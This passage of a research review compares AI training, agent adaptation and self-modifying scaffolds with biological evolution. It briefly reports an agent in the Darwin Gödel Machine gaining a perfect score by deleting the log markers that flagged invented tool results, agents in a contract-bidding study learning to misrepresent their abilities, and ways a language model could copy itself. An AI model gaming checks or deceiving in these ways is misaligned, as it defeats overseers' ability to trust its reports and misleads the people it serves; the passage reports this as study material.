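Random variation can nevertheless produce a similar result. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020) considers a single network that undergoes random mutations and keeps each one with a probability that depends on how it affects the network's error. If the mutations are small enough, the network changes as it would under gradient descent with some random noise. This supports the comparison between training and the direction of genetic change, but the equivalence holds without a population, since the network has no competitors or offspring.

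The predictions that Ku and colleagues confirmed do not depend on evolution either. Suppose the prompt's label is right 90% of the time and the stored label 97% of the time. When they disagree, any method that minimises errors should learn to follow the stored label, or the prompt if the figures are reversed. Wurgaft and colleagues derive similar shifts from statistical reasoning alone. The biological theory was a good guide to which conditions to vary, but its successful predictions are weak evidence that training resembles evolution in other ways.

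The largest gap in these experiments is that a transformer's survival does not depend on its answers. Unlike a badly adapted population, which may die out, a transformer that gives wrong answers for the first 10,000 steps still completes the rest of its training. The experiments therefore cannot show whether in-context learning gives heritable change more time. To test that, researchers would have to start with many models that have different weights, delete those that failed and copy those that succeeded, so that the whole population could die out.

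## A language-model agent in an unfamiliar task: how far adaptation in context reaches

The small transformers could infer the current rule from a few examples in their prompts. An AI agent at work often has to discover the rules by acting, and while its weights stay fixed, it can adapt to them only in context. ARC-AGI-3, a set of computer games without instructions, is an unusually direct test of how far this adaptation goes.

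### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 games that the foundation's studio made for the test. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. A model learns little more from its instructions than that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win.

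A water flea receives its cue from the water, but a player in these games must produce its own by trying actions and seeing what happens. The designers left out words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go" so that general knowledge would help little. The easy first level of each game introduces the basic rules. Later levels combine the rules of earlier ones, so a player that loses what it has learned must learn it again.

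The score depends on how many actions the player needs:

level score = (human actions / agent's actions)²

If the human baseline for a level is 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 scores 25% and one that takes 50 scores 4%. ARC Prize stops an agent after about five times the human number of actions, so 4% is roughly the lowest score for a completed level. Later levels count for more, so an agent that plays the first three of five levels at human pace and then gets stuck scores 40% for the game.

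ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of ten members of the public completed it on their first attempt, so its statement that humans can solve every game means that some people can solve each one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) puts the average tester's score on the 25 public games at about 48%.

### From 0.50% to 62.7%

ARC Prize reports its main results on 55 unpublished "semi-private" games. In March 2026 the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on them. Completing the first level of a five-level game slowly adds only about 0.3% to the game's score, so the model may have finished many of the easy opening levels, but it can't have completed many later ones. Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% on 24 July (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026), and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September (ARC Prize,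 *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

Astra could have scored 62.7% by finishing every level with about 26% more actions than the human baseline, or by playing most levels at human pace and failing the others. The second explanation seems more likely, because ARC Prize observed that leading models usually play about as efficiently as people once they work out a game's rules. ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people even in games they could solve.

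These three models had different weights, and none changed its weights while playing. The rise therefore came mostly from heritable change between models, which gave the later ones more capacity to adapt within a run. The *Daphnia pulex* clones similarly had genetic differences in how strongly they could respond to midges.

Astra's notes give some idea of how it adapted. It recorded object positions, inferred rules and planned moves in a shorthand it made up as it played. One note in a game with movable mechanisms read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a sequence of changes to the parts coloured 8 and 10. The notes entered the context of later turns, so the model could use a rule from an early level in a later one without any change in its weights.

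### The same weights with a better memory

Benchmark researchers call a scaffold a *harness*. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model chooses to write. Its Provider Adapter harness instead uses the tools a model's maker designed for managing context. For Astra, the Provider Adapter harness keeps the private reasoning the model writes before each action and condenses older parts of the history when it grows long, which is called *compaction*.

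ARC Prize ran Astra on the semi-private games with both harnesses and published the results at the same time. The reasoning setting controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
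| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

More reasoning usually raised the score in the Standard harness but made little difference in the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher without reasoning in the adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. In the games that Astra solved under both conditions, the adapter runs also used 49% fewer tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes).

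OpenAI had already investigated why memory matters so much, using an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes but had to interpret the game afresh on each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the oldest messages instead of dropping them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol wrote about a sixth as much text.

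With reasoning off, Astra presumably had little private thinking for the adapter to keep, yet its score still rose from 35.2% to 96.7%. Much of that gain may therefore come from how the adapter handled old context. ARC Prize did not publish separate results for the two features, so how much each contributed is uncertain.

The fairness of the Standard harness is disputed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied to OpenAI that a common setup without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons between companies fair. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* (2026) reports the criticism that Astra's adapter is unavailable to rival developers. These objections are a good reason not to rank companies by the 99.9% score. They matter less for judging how far an agent can adapt, since a deployed agent would normally run with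 its maker's own context management.

### How much the scaffold can add

The two Astra results show that the same weights can have very different capacities to adapt, depending on the scaffold. The Sol results help separate the contributions of weights and scaffold. Both models ran at maximum reasoning.

| Model and games | Standard harness | Reasoning kept and old context condensed |
|---|---|---|
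| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games | 62.7% | 98.6% |

ARC Prize made the semi-private games considerably harder than the public ones. Even so, Astra did better on the semi-private games with the minimal scaffold than Sol did on the public games with the improved scaffold. Between these two models, the change in weights therefore contributed more than the change in memory settings.

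Agents in more elaborate scaffolds can score much higher, at least on games the scaffolds' developers can study. The software vendor Agno reports in *ARC-AGI-Arcade* that Sol scored about 96% on the public games in Agno's scaffold, with no notes from earlier runs. ARC Prize gives such scores little weight because developers can build what they know about the games into the scaffold. To illustrate this, it released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

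In a better-controlled comparison, ARC Prize hired researchers to build general scaffolds while working with three public games, then tested the scaffolds on the whole public set, most of which the researchers had not seen. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a scaffold and 97.1% with one from Duke University. In another game, it scored 0.0% with or without that scaffold. The model evidently had abilities that it did not use in the minimal setup, but the scaffold did not help where it did not suit the game or the weights lacked the necessary ability.

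### How unfamiliar the games were

A score of 99.9% cannot show how far a model can adapt in context. As with the heat-shocked nematodes, finding the limit would take tests beyond the original range.

It is also uncertain how much the games differed from Astra's training data. ARC Prize made the private games deliberately different from the public ones, but outsiders cannot compare them with the training data, which they have not seen. A developer could also generate large numbers of similar games and train on those. ARC Prize believes something like this happened with its two earlier tests, which consisted of puzzles on coloured grids. In one case, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think identified 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning, which is the colour code those puzzles use, although the prompt neither included the code nor named the test.

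ARC Prize reports no such evidence for Astra, but if similar games had been in its training, its success would resemble an organism's plastic response to conditions its ancestors had met. The rise in scores would then show mainly that training had widened the range of familiar conditions, and would reveal less about adaptation outside that range.

According to the March paper, the reasoning of current models, unlike human reasoning, depends on knowledge of the subject acquired in training. Astra's result weakens the strongest form of this argument, since the games require little subject knowledge. But the games are small and deterministic, with a definite way to win, and ARC Prize does not regard the result as proof of general intelligence.

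The games don't change while the player is thinking, so entering a new one is like the single sudden shift in the models of evolutionary rescue. The agent can explore until it understands the rules, and what it has learned remains useful. An environment whose rules kept changing would be harder, because notes from earlier turns could become as misleading as the alga's leftover glycerol.

The visual form of the ARC-AGI-3 games may have added to the difficulty for earlier models. *DiG-bench* (2026), a collection of text games with rules that a player must discover, includes an experiment with text versions of five of these games. People needed fewer steps than models in the originals, but not in the text versions. Visual and spatial reasoning may account for part of the original gap. However, the conversion also changed some puzzles whose logic was spatial, so it may have made the games easier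 in other ways. *DiG-bench* separately compares play with and without the rules given, which helps distinguish failure to discover a rule from failure to use it.

### Learning new rules from a text

Agents also have to follow unfamiliar written rules, such as a particular company's procedures. *CL-bench* (2026), a benchmark by Dou and colleagues, tests this with 1,899 tasks written by human experts. The tasks involve reasoning about a specialised subject, applying a system of rules, carrying out a procedure, or drawing conclusions from data and simulations. Their contexts average 10,400 tokens, with a maximum of 65,000, and contain either new knowledge or knowledge so specialised that a model is unlikely to have learned it in training.

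Dou and colleagues checked that the tasks required the context by removing it from 1,000 of them. GPT-5.1 with high reasoning, the best-performing model at the time, then solved only 0.9%. This control serves the same purpose as raising a water flea in clean water. If the model had done well without the text, its success with the text would not have shown that it was learning from context.

A model can have the text it needs and still use it poorly. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) found that twelve representative methods for such tasks gave only limited gains over simply giving a model the full text. The study also traced 17,502 individual requirements to their sources and found 95.5% of them in the task or its context, mostly stated explicitly. It judged that only 0.4% could not be derived from the text. Models therefore seem more likely to fail because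 they do not find or apply the information than because the text lacks it.

*CLBench-V* (2026) divides these possible failures into three levels, for material that includes charts, maps and scanned pages. If the material is a rulebook for an invented board game, for example, a model at the lowest level has to find the line that gives the value of a red card. At the next level, it has to use that value to score a hand. At the hardest, it has to learn a new way of playing from the rulebook and apply it to a position that the rulebook never describes. A model can therefore fail to respond correctly even when a reliable cue is present.

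These tests do not show how performance declines as a task moves further from a model's training. In experiments on small models, such as Turnbull and Simon's, researchers can control that distance because they choose the training data. Measuring it for a large model would require detailed knowledge of the training data, and *CL-bench* can show only that the answers were not stored in the weights.

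### A finite context

Even a model that can learn the rules has to fit what it learns into a limited context. One frame of an ARC-AGI-3 game has 4,096 cells. If each cell takes one character, the official harness's limit of 175,000 characters fits at most 42 frames. One late level of the game vc33 requires about 50 actions, so an agent could lose its first observations of that level before finishing it.

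Current models can accept much more. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a context window of one million tokens, or about 1,500 printed pages, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon (high)*. At one token per cell, the window would hold about 244 frames.

A model may have trouble using a text even when it fits into the context. Google tested several models on GraphWalks, a benchmark of long-context processing, with texts of 256,000 to one million tokens. *Has Gemini finally awakened?* (ASCII.jp, 2026) reports scores of 84.2% for Argon, 71.8% for Astra and 66.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. These are Google's own figures, and no independent body has confirmed the comparison. They suggest that even the strongest models make many errors when the context is very long.

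Compaction lets a run continue past the context limit, but a summary has to leave things out. Suppose an agent notices on its third move that a grey tile flickers, and the summary omits this because it seemed irrelevant. If the flicker matters 200 moves later, the agent has to discover it again. Astra's high scores show that its summaries preserved enough for these games. In a longer task where more details become important late, summaries would be more likely to omit something the agent needs.

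### What happens when the run ends

An agent that has worked out all the rules of a game loses them when the run ends unless something stores them. Agno's scaffold kept notes from earlier runs and loaded them into later ones. ARC Prize scores first attempts, so losing the rules does not lower the scores, but it would matter to an agent that met the same problem every day.

A developer can make the knowledge permanent by *fine-tuning*, which means training the model further on new material so that its weights change. But this is not always as useful as giving the model the information in context. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave large pretrained models the same information either in context or through fine-tuning, then tested them on questions that required going beyond the literal statements.

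When the information was matched, models could generalise more flexibly from context than from fine-tuning. Some questions require a model to reverse a relation, such as naming the river that flows into Lake Osk after learning that "the Varn flows into Lake Osk". Fine-tuning does not always fail at this, as Lampinen and colleagues found cases in which fine-tuned models could reverse a relation when it formed part of a larger structure of knowledge.

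They also proposed narrowing the gap by adding inferences that a model makes in context to the fine-tuning data. The training text would then include "the river that flows into Lake Osk is the Varn" as well as the original sentence. This is a form of Lamarckian inheritance, because conclusions from one run are trained into the weights that later runs start with. Genetic assimilation reaches a similar outcome through selection instead.

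Agents can also share what they learn while they are still running, as they did during an incident in July 2026, so adaptation can spread between them without being inherited. For instance, an agent that discovered a website's limit on requests could tell nine others, and all ten would slow down. Such a group can explore more and hold more information than a lone agent, because each member has its own context.

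## Agents that inherit prompts and code

A later agent can inherit a changed prompt or scaffold from an earlier one, as well as notes, even when every agent runs on the same weights. Researchers can therefore study heritable change in AI agents by itself if the agents cannot adjust during their own lives.

### A market that selects among prompts

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, did this with populations of 20 agents that answered arithmetic questions for pay. All the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions that open every run. In each of 25 rounds, every agent received the same question, which asked for one product of two five-digit numbers minus another. An agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. The other payments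 depended on the market:

- In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500 units and text was free.
- In the token market, each token an agent wrote cost 1 unit and wrong answers were free.

An agent went bankrupt when its balance fell below zero. To replace it, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had the same model write a varied version of that survivor's prompt, without any information about the market. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds, received no feedback and were never told the payment rule, so they could not respond plastically to it.

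In the accuracy market, an agent breaks even if 80% of its answers are right, but the starting average was 37%. At that rate, an agent loses about 215 units a round and goes bankrupt in the fifth round. In the token market, an agent breaks even at 100 tokens per answer, and one using the starting average of 309 goes bankrupt just as quickly.

Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a neutral condition without payments. In each round they replaced two random agents with rewritten copies of random members of the population. With no selection, any trend would have to come from chance or from how the model rewrites prompts. They ran each condition ten times.

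| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round | Founding prompts with descendants at the end (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 | 5.1 |
| Token market | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 | 1.3 |
| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 | 6.7 |

The changes in both markets were statistically significant and came about through the prompts that survived. Late prompts in the accuracy market included "Double-check your calculations", while those in the token market included "You are a silent calculator".

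Selection may not explain all of the rise in the accuracy market, because accuracy also rose by 29 points in the neutral condition, which had no selection. That rise was not statistically significant, but Pilgrim and colleagues cannot rule out a mutation bias. The model may tend to make prompts more elaborate, which would encourage agents to write out their working. Even so, the accuracy market's final 94% was significantly higher than the neutral condition's 67%. The neutral condition may also overstate the bias in the accuracy market, because it replaced two agents a round, compared with an average of 0.74 in the accuracy market, so its prompts were rewritten more.

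The token market gives clearer evidence of selection. If rewriting alone had any effect, it pushed accuracy and token use up, yet both fell.

Accuracy collapsed in the token market because it depends on how much an agent writes, so selection for short answers also selected for inaccurate ones. Being wrong gave agents no advantage in itself. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82, and it was about as strong in the neutral condition as in the markets. The *Daphnia pulex* clones had a similar constraint, since selection on their sensitivity to midge chemicals would also have changed the strength of their response.

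Selection in the token market also reduced variation. In eight of its ten runs, the whole final population descended from a single founding prompt, which never happened in the neutral condition.

The experiment cannot show evolutionary rescue, because the researchers replaced every bankrupt agent, so the population could not shrink. In the last round of the token market, the average agent still wrote 160 tokens for an income of 100 units, a loss of 60 units. A population that had to fund its own replacements from income might have died out at that point, even though it had halved its token use.

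It also does not show what happens when agents can learn. An agent that saw its balance fall after each long answer might shorten its answers within a few rounds. More agents would then stay solvent, and selection on their prompts would probably weaken, as it did in the plastic populations of the jumping-optimum example. Testing this would require populations whose agents can see their balances and populations whose agents cannot, a payment rule that changes partway through, and no automatic replacement of bankrupt agents.

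### Scaffolds that rewrite themselves

The model that rewrote prompts in the market had no evidence of what had worked. In the *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), agents study their own failures and then change their own code. The system is partly named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the system tests each change on coding tasks instead.

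The weights stay fixed and only the scaffold changes. The system starts with one agent in an archive and repeats three steps:

1. It picks a parent from the archive. An agent's chance rises with its score and falls with the number of children it already has, but never reaches zero.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at the tasks, proposes one new feature and adds it to a copy of its code.
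3. The resulting child attempts ten tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, and a larger set of tasks gives a better estimate of its score.

When an agent inherits a change that its parent made in response to the parent's own experience, the inheritance is Lamarckian. Selection also operates, because agents with higher scores are more likely to become parents.

Zhang and colleagues ran the loop 80 times with Claude 3.5 Sonnet writing the changes. The first agent had tools for running commands and for viewing and replacing whole files. Its descendants could view selected lines and replace short pieces of text. They also made several attempts at a task and used another model to pick the best one. Performance rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified, which contains problems from existing software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which contains exercises in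 several programming languages.

In one comparison, the original agent wrote all the changes and progress soon slowed, so improved agents were apparently better at improving agents. In another, the system kept only the latest working version, and one bad change made later progress harder. The best agent's ancestors included two versions that scored lower than their own parents. In a market, such agents might have gone bankrupt before they had descendants, but an archive preserves them, so a temporary loss of performance cannot end a lineage.

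The size of the gains is less certain. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search but 30.7% on the full benchmark. The starting agent scored about 14% on both. Some of the drop from 38.0% to 30.7% probably reflects regression to the mean, as in the guppy data.

OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. The audit also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. Comparing the first and best agents is still useful because both used the same model weights and faced the same tests. However, a better scaffold may have helped partly by letting the model make better use of solutions it had already seen. This is less of a concern for Polyglot, which Zhang and colleagues chose partly because it was less likely to have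 been in the training data.

### Comparing failures before changing the code

Later systems kept the archive and changed how they search it. One, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, judges an agent partly by how well its descendants perform. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds on that system and changes the evidence an agent sees before it edits itself.

*Reaction-norm mutation* shows an agent its attempts at two different tasks and asks it to find a weakness common to both. The term is borrowed from biology because the same agent performs differently on different tasks. *Cross-lineage hybridization* shows an agent how an agent from a different lineage attempted the same task. The first agent then tries to build the useful behaviour into its own code, without copying the other's.

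Comparing failures could make repairs more accurate. Suppose each task depends on five features of the scaffold, and an agent fails a task because one of them is faulty. Repairing one of the five at random has a 20% chance of targeting the right one. If the same fault causes the agent to fail a second task, and the two tasks share only two features, the chance rises to 50%. Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this in a simplified model, and their simulations show that the advantage disappears if the comparison doesn't make repairs more accurate.

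Liu and colleagues tested the method with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model. On a subset of Polyglot, the starting scaffold scored 50.8%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine raised this to 77.9% and the new method raised it to 93.2%, with the same number of evaluations and code changes. The new method scored 79.7% without reaction-norm mutation and 74.6% without hybridization. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the older method scored 73.3% and the new one 78.3%, a difference of only three tasks. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the expense of these experiments limited them to small subsets and few independent runs.

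The improved scaffolds also worked with other models. For each result in the table, researchers developed a scaffold with one model and then ran it unchanged with another. All scores are from SWE-bench Verified, using 200 tasks for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 60 for the Mendel Gödel Machine.

| System | Model during development | New model | Starting scaffold | Improved scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
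| Darwin Gödel Machine | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.0% | 75.0% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 50.0% | 66.7% |

Unlike an animal, which cannot exchange its genotype and keep its inherited machinery, an agent can keep its scaffold when its weights are replaced. Changes to a scaffold can therefore outlast the model that made them, but how much they help depends on the weights. For example, the same scaffold added 40 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 10 with o3-mini.

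Improvements also carried over to other kinds of task, but unevenly. The agent that the Darwin Gödel Machine developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent developed on Polyglot itself. In the later comparison, on the harder benchmark SWE-bench Pro, the starting scaffold scored 16.7%, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's scaffold scored 13.3%, and the new method's scaffold scored 26.7%.

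### Turning experience into instructions

Changing instructions takes less work than changing code. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Ying and colleagues in which agents bid against one another for contracts. Each agent rewrote its own system instructions based on its experience, so it started each new attempt with what it had concluded from the last. The agents learned to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts.

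In that study, individual agents adapt without needing selection among them. A new agent that started from the rewritten instructions would be deceptive from its first bid without having learned why deception works.

The same step can be part of an ordinary tool. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding agent whose scaffold passes useful tool results to a memory component, which can affect what the model sees later. According to the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), some recent methods optimise the whole context, including the strategy for assembling it.

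*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), another survey, describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a software problem. Later runs inherit those tools only if they start from the modified scaffold.

### How much faster inherited learning can be

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a model to compare selection alone with learning that descendants inherit. In each generation, all individuals face the same environment, which is in one of two states. Action *a* succeeds in one state and action *b* in the other. An individual that chooses the successful action leaves *m* offspring, and the rest leave none.

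The inherited behaviour, *f*, is the probability that an individual chooses *a*. If *a* succeeds in a share *p* of generations, a lineage grows fastest in the long run when *f* equals *p*. If every individual chose the action that succeeds more often, the lineage would die out the first time the other action succeeded. The best behaviour is therefore a form of diversified bet-hedging, like that of the parent that has some offspring suited to salty years and others suited to dilute years.

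Lo and Zhao measure maladaptation by the growth a lineage loses per generation compared with the best behaviour. They call it *growth regret*:

lost growth = *p* × ln(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) × ln[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*)]

It is zero when *f* equals *p* and, for small errors, grows roughly with the square of the distance between them, much like the loss of fitness in the earlier models.

Suppose *p* falls suddenly from 0.9 to 0.5, so that the best rate of choosing *a* falls too. A lineage that still chooses *a* 90% of the time loses 0.51 per generation, so it typically grows by only 60% as much as a well-adapted one (*e*^−0.51 ≈ 0.60). If one individual in a million already has the new best behaviour, its lineage grows about 1.67 times as much as the others each generation, and needs ln(1,000,000)/0.51, or about 27 generations, to make up half of the population. Lost growth for the whole population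 falls below 0.01 after about 30 generations. Chance variation in the sequence of states can easily shift these times by ten generations.

With inherited learning, the behaviour moves a fixed fraction λ (lambda) of the remaining distance in every generation:

next *f* = *f* + λ × (*p* − *f*)

If λ is 0.2, the rate falls from 0.90 to 0.82 after one generation, 0.756 after two, and 0.567 after eight. Lost growth is then 0.009, so it has fallen below 0.01 in about a quarter of the time selection took.

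Lo and Zhao do not include learning that is lost when the individual dies, but their equations allow a comparison. The table assumes that every newborn starts at 0.90, reaches 0.82 by learning, and passes on the original 0.90. It also assumes that a successful action leaves three offspring.

| | No learning | Learning without inheritance | Inherited learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of choosing *a* in generation 8 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.57 |
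| Lost growth in generation 8 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.009 |
| Typical growth factor in generation 8 | 0.90 | 1.15 | 1.49 |
| When the well-adapted lineage reaches half the population | Generation 27 | Generation 52 | Never |

Without learning, most of the population shrinks by about 10% per generation until the rare lineage takes over. Plasticity alone stops the decline here, but the same shortfall returns in every generation, and selection takes almost twice as long to correct it as it does without learning. Inherited learning removes the shortfall, and it removes the rare lineage's advantage so quickly that the lineage never rises above a few individuals in a million.

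Inherited learning has its largest advantage over selection when well-adapted lineages are rare. If the well-adapted lineage is ten times rarer, selection needs 4.5 more generations. If no such lineage exists, selection cannot adapt the population, because the model has no mutation. Neither change would noticeably delay a population that learns.

The result can reverse in the very long run. Inherited learning ultimately closes the gap faster only if λ exceeds a threshold, 0.4 in this example. With a λ of 0.2, selection alone would overtake it after about 48 generations, because learning weakens selection and then closes the last of the gap more slowly than strong selection would. By then, lost growth is below one part in a billion in both populations, so the reversal has no practical importance.

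Lo and Zhao's own example is a smaller shift, from 0.40 to 0.60, with one well-adapted individual in 10,000 and a λ of 0.1. In their simulations, lost growth fell to 1% of its initial value after about 145 generations with selection alone and 22 with inherited learning. They also modelled agents that try out variants of themselves before learning and keep the one an evaluator judges best. The same drop took 6.2 generations with one variant per generation and 4.1 with five. Each added variant helps less, because in this example no single variant can close more than half of the remaining gap.

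### When the evaluator is wrong

These results assume that learning always moves behaviour in the right direction, but the guppies' gene activity shows that adjustment can go the wrong way. Lo and Zhao therefore also modelled an evaluator with the wrong target. In this model, learning and search move behaviour towards the wrong target exactly as fast as they would towards the right one, and extra variants get it there sooner.

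Suppose the best rate is again 0.5 but the evaluator's target is 0.7. After eight generations with a λ of 0.2, the rate is about 0.73. Measured against the evaluator's target, lost growth has fallen from 0.15 to 0.003, which looks like near-complete success. The real loss, measured against the best rate, is still 0.12 and will never fall below 0.087. Generating more variants would improve the measured result faster but leave this minimum unchanged.

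In the model, selection eventually corrects the error, because survival depends on the real environment and the well-adapted lineage still has an advantage. That advantage is much smaller than if the others had learned nothing, so a lineage starting at one in a million would need about 140 generations to reach half the population, instead of 27. A partly correct response reduces the immediate loss but delays the full correction, as plasticity did after a sudden shift.

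This correction works only if survival depends on the outcome that people care about. In the token market it did not, so selection itself produced the bad answers. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, evaluation scores decide which agents become parents. Lo and Zhao cite a case from that project in which the evaluation used markers in an agent's logs to detect invented results from tools the agent never ran. A descendant got a perfect score by removing the markers. If such a change raises an agent's score, the agent is more likely to become a parent and pass the change on to its descendants.

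### Inheritance as a shortcut and as a trap

Lo and Zhao's rule specifies how fast learning changes behaviour, but not how individuals learn. In *Inherited Learning in an Artificial Ecology*, Wu, Li and Yu (2026) simulated individuals that had to learn from their own actions and could die. The individuals lived on a 32-by-32 grid and could rest, harvest or divide. Each had an inherited table of action values, which stayed fixed for life, and a working copy, which guided its actions and changed as it learned. When an individual divided, it could write part of what it had learned into its offspring's inherited table.

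Wu and colleagues compared populations that passed on real learning with populations that received random updates of the same size. A population counted as established once it filled at least 95% of the sites in five consecutive samples. With 512 inherited updates, the populations that passed on real learning became established in all 20 runs, after an average of 2,290 sweeps of the grid.

When the random updates were scattered over the whole table, only two of 20 populations became established. That control was too weak, because about a quarter of the changes (measured by their squared size) went to situations an individual could never encounter. In a stricter control, the random updates affected the same situations as real learning but scrambled the preferences between actions. Eighteen of 20 populations then became established, but took about three times as long on average. In this comparison,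 inheriting useful preferences mainly made establishment faster.

To find out why, Wu and colleagues let populations use up their 512 updates and then erased the action preferences from newborns' working copies, leaving the inherited tables intact. Only six of 20 populations became established, compared with all 20 when newborns kept their preferences. Faster learning in newborns made up for much of the loss. Inherited preferences therefore seem to help largely by sparing offspring from learning the same things again, and an individual that learns fast enough needs them less. Whether real or random updates did better could also depend on when the inherited updates stopped, so a single comparison between populations with and without inherited learning could be misleading.

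Writing learning into descendants can also destroy useful variation. *A Fresh Look at Lamarckian Evolution and the Baldwin Effect* (Benito, Lutzeyer and Doerr, 2026) compares Lamarckian and Baldwinian evolutionary algorithms, which solve problems by repeatedly mutating candidate solutions and keeping the best. Both versions improve each candidate with a short local search, which corresponds to learning, before scoring it. The Lamarckian version then replaces the original candidate with the improved one, while the Baldwinian version counts the improvement towards the score but lets descendants inherit the original.

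One of their problems is to find the largest set of points in a network in which no two are connected. The local search repairs a faulty set by repeatedly removing the point with the most connections to others in the set. Suppose B and C are each connected to A, D and E, with no other connections. The best set is A, D and E, but the program currently has B and C.

- If a mutation adds A, the repair removes it again, because A conflicts with two points and B and C with only one each. The Lamarckian program is back where it started. It cannot leave B and C unless a mutation adds at least two of the other points at once.
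- The Baldwinian program gives the set A, B, C a score of 2, the same as before, but descendants still inherit A. Later mutations can add D and then E. B and C now conflict with three points each, so the repair removes them and the score rises to 3.

The local search hides a mutation's harmful effects until other mutations make that mutation useful. If the program writes the repaired version back, it deletes these intermediate steps.

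Benito and colleagues tested both versions on six collections of 7,500 networks each. The Baldwinian version found larger sets on average in five of them, for example 42.1 points against 37.8 in one collection of large random networks. In the sixth, the Lamarckian version did slightly better, averaging 37.1 points against 36.9. Both did better than ordinary evolution without local search in all six collections. They were almost tied on a different problem, dividing a network in two so that as many connections as possible cross between the parts.

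Their mathematical analysis of a simple algorithm with one parent and one offspring reaches a similar result for deceptive problems, which are designed so that small improvements lead away from the best solution. Longer deceptive blocks steeply increase the time the Lamarckian version needs, but they don't make the Baldwinian version's time grow any faster with problem size.

This does not contradict Lo and Zhao. The behaviour in their model has only one quantity to adjust and can approach its optimum without ever getting worse, so inherited learning is quick and there are no intermediate steps to lose. An agent that rewrites a large scaffold probably faces a problem closer to the network one, since several changes may be useful only in combination. The Darwin Gödel Machine reduces the risk of losing intermediate steps by keeping old versions in its archive.

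Benito and colleagues also tried writing the improvement back only some of the time. The best probability of doing so was 0.15 for the independent sets and 0.9 for the division problem. This mixture had no systematic advantage over always or never writing it back, whichever suited the problem.

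## Agents that copy themselves: what the copies inherit

In the simulated market and the Darwin Gödel Machine, the researchers' programs made the copies and decided which agents had descendants. An agent could also copy itself, and what its copies inherited would depend on how it did so. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) compared five ways a language model could reproduce and tested three of them, mostly with models small enough to train from scratch in every generation.

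| Method | What the offspring inherits | Source of variation | Cost of a copy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the weight file | The exact weights | None | A file copy | Replicates but cannot evolve |
| Write out a training program and train a new model with it | The text of the program | Errors in writing the text | Training a small model | Evolves; parts under selection improve and the rest drift |
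| Copy the weights with random changes | The changed weights | The random changes | A file copy | Populations die out, stop changing, or improve a little and stall |
| Teach a new model from the parent's output | The program and part of the parent's knowledge | Errors in writing the text | Billions of tokens and days of computing | The program survives almost intact, the knowledge only in part |
| Copy the weights and fine-tune the copy | The weights and a collection of training text | Changes to the training text | One fine-tuning run | Not tested |

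Other researchers had already shown that a model can copy its weight file. These copies are identical, so selection has no differences to act on. Each of the other methods reintroduces variation.

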